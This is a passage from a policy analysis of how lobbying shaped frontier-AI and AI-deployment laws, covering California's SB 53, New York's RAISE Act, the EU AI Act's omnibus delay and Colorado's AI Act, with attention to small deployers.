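Other things changed between the two bills, which limits what the comparison can show. Newsom had received expert advice, and models had improved. He may also have wanted to sign something after Congress had failed to act. But protecting small firms is a poor explanation for why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed the later bill, because SB 1047 already exempted nearly all of them.

### The expert group

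After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to recommend an approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had written against SB 1047. She was also a founder of World Labs, a start-up that Fortune noted had raised $230 million, and she had far more money and access than an ordinary small deployer.

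*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's advice. Two dozen outside experts reviewed a first draft, and the report lists none of them with a company affiliation. The group then published a draft in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions through an online feedback form. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of these, so industry sent at least 15.

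That balance is more even than in the EU's meeting records, but it doesn't separate developers from deployers. The feedback was summarised without naming anyone, to respect the privacy terms on the form.

According to the summary, many people commented on particular uses of AI, and some wanted rules for specific uses instead of rules for models. The summary classed these comments as outside the report's scope, on the understanding that Newsom had limited it to frontier models. A deployer's comment about its own industry would have been listed among topics for future inquiry.

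One addition to the final version, in a footnote, concerned downstream firms more closely. It said lawmakers may want to set different duties for a model's first developer and for a firm that modifies the model, so that the duties stay proportionate, but it proposed no threshold. The final version attributes its revisions to feedback, further review and the pace of change in AI, so the source of this point is unclear.

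SB 53 adopted some of the group's advice and departed from the rest:

| Advice in the California Report | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish information about safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Consider more openness about how developers acquire data | No such duty |
| Use third-party evaluation and protect outside researchers who do it | Large developers report how far outside evaluators took part |
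| Protect whistleblowers, and consider people who are not employees | Protection for employees who work on severe risks, but not for contractors |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users report them too | Adopted |
| Make thresholds easy to update | A state department recommends updates every year, but legislators must pass them |
| Avoid general measures of company size | A revenue threshold of $500 million |

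California's incident-reporting rule gives deployers a small role. A start-up that sees a frontier model cause serious harm can report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public. The office must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### How opponents narrowed SB 53

An early version of SB 53 covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* analysis recorded no timely opposition to that version. In July 2025, after the expert report, an Assembly committee approved a much broader bill and added mandatory third-party audits, despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

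California's SB 53 included an audit requirement for less than two months. Legislators removed it in one round of late-summer amendments, although the audits would not have started until 2030. In the next round, they removed the attorney general's power to update a key definition, as the successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page show.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and lists 13 changes. Official documents rarely connect lobbying to legal wording so plainly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it, along with unions, civil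 society and AI safety groups.

Three of the 13 changes were specifically for smaller developers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and gave frontier developers with less revenue a simpler report to publish. Most of the other ten reduced duties or risks for large developers. For example, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Developers also no longer had to publish assessments of models they used only internally.

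None of the 13 changes specifically addressed deployers. The California Chamber of Commerce came closest to representing them, because it speaks for businesses of all kinds, including many that use AI. But the analysis does not link changes to particular opponents, and a deployer would have gained little from a lower fine on its supplier.

How much the opponents won depends on which earlier bill is used for comparison. They got the July bill's audits removed, but the enacted law still requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The early Senate bill had no such requirement, so they lost ground relative to it. Legislators may also have added the audits partly to have something to trade away. Success is hard to measure from the EU's published drafts for the same reason.

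OpenAI's request fits this mixed pattern. On 11 August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking him to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer. The enacted law accepts a substitute only for incident reporting, where developers can follow a federal rule instead if it is at least as strict as California's and the Office of Emergency Services designates it. The EU's Code does not qualify. The office got its role in the bill only in September, after Lehane's letter, so the letter could have contributed to the clause's final form. A wish to avoid conflict with federal law would also explain it.

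#### What SB 53 gave deployers

The enacted text of *SB 53* (2025), as posted on GovBuddy, requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model. The report must state the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

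An American start-up that sells hospitals a triage tool like the Lyon company's could learn from the transparency report SB 53 requires whether its supplier allows medical use, but not how often the model misreads symptoms. The EU's documentation duty is at least meant to help downstream firms meet their own obligations, whereas California wrote SB 53 to inform the public and the state about disasters.

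Deployers also lost the clause against shifting liability. SB 53 creates no liability for damage, so legislators had less reason to include the clause. The law therefore doesn't protect a small firm whose supplier's terms make it responsible for any harm.

SB 53 counts the computing power used in both original training and later modifications toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might think it had made a frontier model of its own. However, the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and a start-up that used 10²¹ operations is far below the threshold. The law has no separate threshold for firms that modify models, although the California Report had raised the issue.

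### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier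 AI Models* (April 2026).

The change of threshold helps some young developers with large investments and few customers. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training but earned only $50 million a year would have had full duties under the bill as passed, but has only limited duties, if any, under the amended law. A deployer that trains no frontier model was exempt under both versions.

New York's amendments also show how influence in one state can spread to another. Opponents of California's bill had won a higher revenue threshold and lower fines in September. When New York's leaders adopted much of California's approach in December, they adopted those concessions too. Companies also lobbied in Albany, but the concessions there aren't completely separate evidence of their influence, because part of the bargaining had already happened in Sacramento.

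In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills under discussion in New York and Illinois that would have required annual audits. New York's final law does not require audits. Illinois legislators returned to frontier AI in 2026 with SB 315.

### What the exemptions for small firms show

The compute threshold in these laws already excludes nearly every small firm, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. A separate exemption for small firms therefore exempts few additional firms, though politicians often cite such exemptions as proof that they listened to small firms.

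A revenue threshold therefore matters only to a company that can spend at least that much on a training run while earning less than $500 million a year. Such a company needs rich investors, so the exemption benefits venture capital firms that finance new frontier developers far more than a start-up that rents a model or a clinic that uses the start-up's product.

#### Did small firms cause the exemptions?

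The higher threshold in SB 53 is the best evidence that lobbying changed an exemption, because the committee said that legislators raised it to satisfy opponents. But the named opponents were large business associations, which may have asked for the change on behalf of smaller members or because they wanted fewer companies regulated. "Little Tech" investors had also made small firms' costs a central issue in 2024, so legislators knew about the complaint before they drafted SB 53.

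Anticipation of objections about start-ups probably explains more of the basic design than the letters do. Wiener included the 10²⁶ threshold when he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, months before most of the letters arrived. SB 53's opening findings state that legislation should track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A legislator who expects to hear that a bill will kill start-ups can address that objection in the first draft, behaviour that Stigler's argument about small firms predicts.

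The same findings support a third explanation, that legislators chose to address the largest risks first. The legislators wrote that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further laws may then be necessary. They would hardly have included this warning if they had meant to favour small businesses permanently. Compute is a rough measure of risk, and few models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a bill about catastrophes would probably have excluded most small firms even if nobody had raised their interests.

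The revenue threshold is harder to explain by risk, because a developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer. Bommasani and colleagues warned against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with influential models. They accepted that a revenue or staff threshold can make sense if the aim is to shield new companies. Legislators' choice of a revenue threshold showed that they also cared about costs to smaller developers, and it went against the general advice of the experts whose report the bill was supposed to implement.

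Risk probably explains the compute threshold, anticipation the decision to add a revenue threshold, and lobbying the increase of that revenue threshold to $500 million. This makes little difference for deployers, because all three explanations concern companies that train models.

The exemptions test the theory of raising rivals' costs, which predicts that large developers would oppose them. Anthropic supported SB 53 with the exemption in it, and Lehane asked for an easier way for frontier developers to comply, not for rules on smaller ones. A wish for lighter duties, or in Anthropic's case for some regulation, explains this conduct better than a plan to exclude competitors does.

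### Agreements and bills that developers supported

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

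A voluntary accord needs no hearings, public drafts or votes, so deployers have no formal chance to comment. All six signatories train AI models or sell the chips for them, and none is mainly a customer of other companies' models. A deployer might benefit if outside auditors find problems in a model it uses, but no contract or law gives it the right to see their findings.

The accord also revives outside audits, which lobbying had removed from SB 53. The associations that opposed compulsory audits in California overlap with the companies that accepted auditors in Washington, but the accord is voluntary. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment, while violating the July 2025 version of SB 53 could have brought a fine of up to $10 million. Several serious incidents in the summer of 2026 had also made companies more willing to accept outside checks. Their change of position therefore does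 not necessarily mean that their opposition the year before was insincere.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed California bills on outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations certify AI developers' safety practices and that certified developers have a legal defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register and standards of conduct for AI auditors. Unlike the accord, both bills went through public committees, where any business could send a letter.

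A small deployer could sensibly support AB 1405 but oppose the part of SB 813 that would protect certified developers from lawsuits, while a developer would gain from both. A trustworthy certificate would help a 20-person company choose a supplier without testing every model itself, and AB 1405's rules for auditors would make the certificate more credible. But if the developer were protected, an injured patient might instead sue the company that sold the triage tool, or the hospital.

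### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Large developers and some start-ups have often argued for one national standard instead of different state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

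Neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord can repeal a state law. Only Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution, could pre-empt one. California's legislators prepared for both possibilities. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. It also requires the state department that reviews its definitions to follow federal ones where they suit the law's purposes. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so large developers have uniform rules within the state, though not across the country.

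Pre-empting only the frontier laws would change little for small deployers, because those laws give them no duties. Their costs depend much more on state laws about particular uses of AI, such as Colorado's. A federal law that displaced both kinds would help start-ups that sell hiring or credit tools in many states, and it would also free developers from SB 53 and RAISE. This gives the two groups a reason to campaign together, even if the start-ups don't object to the frontier laws.

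## Rules that changed after deployers objected

Deployers had little visible effect on the rules for frontier models, but those rules mostly bind other companies. The EU AI Act's high-risk provisions and Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on deployers themselves. These duties apply to AI used in areas such as hiring and health care, whatever model it runs on, so they are not frontier-model rules. In both places, legislators delayed or cut the duties before they took effect, which suggests that deployers are not weak lobbyists in general.

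### The campaign to stop the clock

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machines and medical devices. At a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in June 2025, Poland presented a proposal to delay the Act. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on the day of the meeting, strongly supported the delay and said the Act was already penalising "developers and small businesses".

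Four weeks later, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). The pause would have covered both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to start within a month. This is probably the petition that Meta cited when it refused to sign the Code of Practice.

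The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published the letter and now lists 58 signatories. Many are large deployers, such as Airbus, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and Carrefour. But the start-up associations of Germany and the Netherlands also signed, as did the heads of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which train their own models. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, one of three initiators of the June 2023 letter, signed for the initiative. As in 2023, the letter doesn't separate what deployers wanted from what model makers wanted.

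The idea of a postponement also can't have originated with the letter, because Poland had acted first and the signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about one. The Commission rejected a postponement the day after the letter. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

In the autumn, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a narrower request. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), asked that the duties for SMEs start six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments where firms can test their systems) were in place. He reported that the standards bodies had published only 15 of 45 planned standards, that only eight of the 27 member states had clearly named the authorities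 that would supervise companies, and that by May only Spain had a sandbox ready.

*Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's joint letter to the Commission, asked for enforcement to be delayed for firms of every size. Enforcement would start in August 2027 at the earliest, and later if the tools had not been ready for six months by then.

The alliance did not ask in either text for a delay to the model rules. Toffaletti wrote that large model providers could absorb the burden of an uncertain law, and that the EU should resist pressure from "powerful incumbents". This fits the alliance's earlier campaigns, because it had wanted duties on large model makers since 2022.

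According to the European Parliament's research service, SMEs that answered the Commission's consultation in September and October 2025 asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Other business representatives asked for later compliance dates.

### From the proposal to the final dates

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after its refusal, the Commission proposed a delay. Under the wording reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the start date would depend on the Commission deciding that standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for listed uses and 12 months after it for regulated products. Without a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

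The six months matched the SME alliance's request, and the 12 months matched that of DigitalEurope and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. Both are round numbers that officials could have chosen on their own, so the match is weak evidence of influence. The European AI Forum's president, Daniel Abbou, said the Commission was responding to "a long-standing demand" by start-ups. He had signed the July letter, so he was also claiming credit for its success.

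Large and small firms then disagreed about whether the date should depend on standards and guidance. SMEunited, another association of small firms, wanted to keep that link. CCIA wanted fixed dates, and so did AFME's banks, whose position paper *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) called a delay of the high-risk deadline the "highest priority". The Council and Parliament's committees both chose fixed dates in March 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept only the two latest dates in the Commission's proposal.

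The practical difference depends on when the tools are ready. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the standards committee had indicated the full set of standards might not be available before December 2026. The table shows when the duties for listed uses would start if all the tools were ready in December 2026 or a year later.

| Rule for the start date | Tools ready in December 2026 | Tools ready in December 2027 |
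|---|---|---|
| SME alliance's request | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| DigitalEurope's request | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Commission's proposal | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Final law | December 2027 | December 2027 |

If the tools arrive in December 2026, small firms get four months more than the alliance asked for. If they arrive a year later, small firms get six months less and have to comply on the day the standards appear. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but firms bear the risk that standards will be late. The alliance considers standards the only clear way for an SME to prove compliance, so this risk is probably greater for a 20-person company than for a bank with its own lawyers.

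The companies behind the July letter got 16 of the 24 months they wanted for listed uses, and 12 of 24 for regulated products.

#### A late decision

AFME wanted lawmakers to separate the delay from the rest of the omnibus, if necessary, so that the delay could pass sooner. Pulse+IT, a digital health news site, reported on a joint statement in which other organisations also asked for a standalone delay. Lawmakers kept the package together. They had hoped to agree on it in late April 2026, but disputes over regulated products held them up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

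The EU published the law on 24 July (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*), nine days before the duties would have started. In December, William Fry had advised companies to keep preparing because nobody knew whether the omnibus would pass. A small firm that followed this advice had already paid some of the costs that the delay was supposed to postpone.

#### Machines and staff training

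Some manufacturers of regulated products got a change in the rules as well as a delay. In March 2026, several business organisations asked for the AI requirements on these products to be moved into the safety laws that already covered them. The final law did this for machinery. For products such as medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it can limit because existing law gives equivalent protection.

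The change is therefore settled for machine builders, but the Lyon company with the triage tool has to wait for the Commission. ACT had asked for the change on behalf of start-ups in both industries.

The omnibus also softened a duty on nearly every business that uses AI at work. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to drop the obligation and estimated that this would save businesses €222.75 million a year. It estimated smaller savings, €68–204 million, from delaying the high-risk rules.

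### Why the model rules started on time

Model developers failed to delay their own duties, although deployers succeeded in delaying theirs. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned, according to King & Spalding. The delay requested in the July letter would have covered these rules, Meta had asked the Commission to pause the entire Act, and CCIA had wanted the rules to apply only 12 months after codes of practice or other guidance became available.

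Timing explains part of the contrast. The July letter came 30 days before the model rules started, and the omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so the EU could not have amended the law in time. However, the Commission's power to enforce the model rules did not begin until August 2026. The Commission could have proposed in November to postpone that power, but it did not.

Another reason is that developers had their compliance tool, the Code of Practice, which the chairs finished three weeks before the model rules applied. Most of the standards for high-risk systems were still missing at that point, which gave Commission officials a practical reason to delay the high-risk duties but not the model rules.

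Providers of generative AI got less extra time than the deployers' 16 months. They got four more months to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. The Commission had proposed six months and CCIA had asked for 12.

### Late standards, Washington and large developers

Late standards best explain which duties were delayed. The final law gives this reason, and the alliance's count of missing standards supports it. The late standards also explain why the model rules were treated differently and why governments supported a delay. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports that some member states, at a discussion in September 2025, called for suspending the high-risk duties because the standards were late, though they wanted the suspension to be "limited and targeted".

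Late standards only partly explain the fixed dates. If lawmakers had cared only about readiness, they could have kept the Commission's link, which let the duties start earlier once the tools were ready. Companies were also partly responsible for the delay, since a dispute over an international quality-management standard that large US technology companies favoured had held up the standards committee for more than a year.

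Pressure from the US government may explain why the Commission changed its mind between July and November. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, quotes a senior EU official saying that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. Officials also feared trade retaliation and the loss of American intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. But the administration had also objected to the Code of Practice for models, so if its pressure had been decisive, American model developers should have gained more than a four-month extension of the deadline for marking content.

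Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) argues that large developers caused the delay to the high-risk duties. It compares the Commission's proposal with requests from Meta, CCIA and DigitalEurope, and the texts match on the delay. But banks, telecoms companies and the SME alliance also wanted the delay, so the match doesn't show whose request mattered.

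In the same analysis, campaigners conclude that lobbying by insurers was probably decisive for a proposal in a separate bill to relax data-protection rules on automated decisions. Insurers are deployers that use such decisions to set prices and assess customers. The conclusion is more persuasive because the campaigners' main argument is that Big Tech was to blame.

#### Objections from civil society

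In July 2025, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act (Stieffatre, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). They argued that no credible evidence showed deregulation was necessary, and that even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty. The point about legal certainty has some force, because firms that had prepared for August 2026 lost the advantage of being ready.

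Later critics also objected to the procedure. The Commission published no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, a letter from about 40 organisations, argued that the changes went far beyond technical matters and left people without timely protection from systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools. It asked lawmakers to reject the omnibus.

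Critics failed to stop the delay but won a partial concession on registration. DigitalEurope wanted to end the requirement for companies to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed this. The Council and Parliament's committees both restored a simplified registration duty. Business groups therefore had more success with the delay, which many governments already supported, than with removing a public record of companies' own judgements.

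### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI used for important decisions in areas such as jobs, health care, education and housing. It required reasonable care to avoid discrimination, as well as risk-management programmes, impact assessments, notices to consumers and a right to appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The duty of care applied to both developers and deployers. A "developer" under the law could be a start-up that had built a hiring tool on a model rented from another company.

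Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law imposes no duty of care on developers or deployers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It also doesn't require bias audits. Deployers must still explain an adverse decision and offer human review on request, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*.

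Colorado's deployers therefore gained more than Europe's, because legislators removed some of their main duties and did not simply postpone them.

#### The governor

Governor Jared Polis has the best-documented role. He signed the 2024 law "with reservations" and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. When they failed to agree in the regular 2025 session, he called a special session, partly to consider amendments to it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). His office presented the 2026 bill as a way to keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", in a statement summarised in MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026).

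Lindblom's theory would predict this concern with investment even without much lobbying. Polis also had help in the legislature. Senior leaders in both chambers sponsored the bill, which had support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

#### Technology companies and the US government

xAI, which trains the Grok models, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Colorado's attorney general also said that he would not enforce it that summer while the new legislation was pending, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports. Supporters of the old law then had less to lose by accepting a weaker one.

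The lawsuit is probably a better explanation for the urgency in May than for the whole retreat, because Polis had been asking for changes for two years. He also had reservations before the Trump administration took office, so federal pressure can't have caused them.

One deletion does suggest federal influence. Colorado's new law omits a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Deployers worried about audit costs would have had little reason to make that provision their main complaint.

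Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the main changes to a report by a bipartisan legislative committee, and the committee's creation to growing concern about overregulation. It cites the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act as a sign of that concern, but the agreement can't have prompted the committee because the EU reached it in May 2026, the month Polis signed the bill.

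#### Local businesses, schools and hospitals

Local deployers' contribution is harder to establish. Lowenstein Sandler mentions "significant industry criticism" of the 2024 law, which could include criticism from a Denver employer as well as a large developer. Schools and hospitals also had an interest, because the law covered decisions about education and health care. A legislator who distrusts technology companies might listen to a hospital that expects to pay for audits, but that doesn't show that hospitals changed any votes.

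The text doesn't show which of these groups prompted the change either, since it drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers. To separate their influence, a researcher would have to compare the groups' testimony and suggested amendments from 2025 and 2026 with the successive bills. If hospitals asked early for a change that technology companies had not sought, and it later appeared in the text, that would be good evidence of deployers' influence.

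Late technical standards are not a plausible cause of the change in Colorado, because the state does not use the EU's system of officially listed standards. Civil society groups saw the outcome as a loss of protection, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, but may never learn whether the hiring tool treats a whole group unfairly, because the employer no longer has to audit it for bias before using it.

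### When deployers get what they ask for

Deployers in both places had much more money at stake than they do under a frontier-model rule. According to the joint statement that Pulse+IT reported, the Commission estimated that the AI Act would initially cost an SME that develops a high-risk system up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. A 16-month delay therefore postpones up to €200,000 in recurring costs. The 1% price rise in the earlier example would cost the Lyon company €800 over the same period.

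These are maximum figures, and the organisations that cited them wanted a delay. But the Commission's original impact assessment gave a much lower maximum, €10,000 per company, and even that is more than 12 times the price rise. A firm with this much to lose has a stronger reason to write to a minister or pay an association.

The deployers in both cases also asked for changes that large developers had no reason to oppose, so none had to overcome the developers' opposition to get its main request. A later deadline or a lighter duty of care places no burden on a model supplier, and may help it sell more to hospitals and employers. By contrast, requests for better documentation, such as those that appliedAI Institute for Europe made during the drafting of the Code of Practice, create work for the supplier.

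The officials who supported deployers had their own reasons to act. Poland proposed a delay before the chief executives wrote their letter, and Polis wanted changes from the day he signed the law. European deployers could also point to the 30 missing standards, a problem anyone could check, and this let the Commission present a delay as good administration. Colorado's deployers had no equivalent, but their governor kept returning to the issue, and by the end they also had a court order.

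Small deployers shared in these gains but did not control the terms. The SME alliance wanted the high-risk duties to wait until the standards were ready, while CCIA and the banks wanted a fixed date. If the standards are still not ready in December 2027, small firms will have to comply without them.
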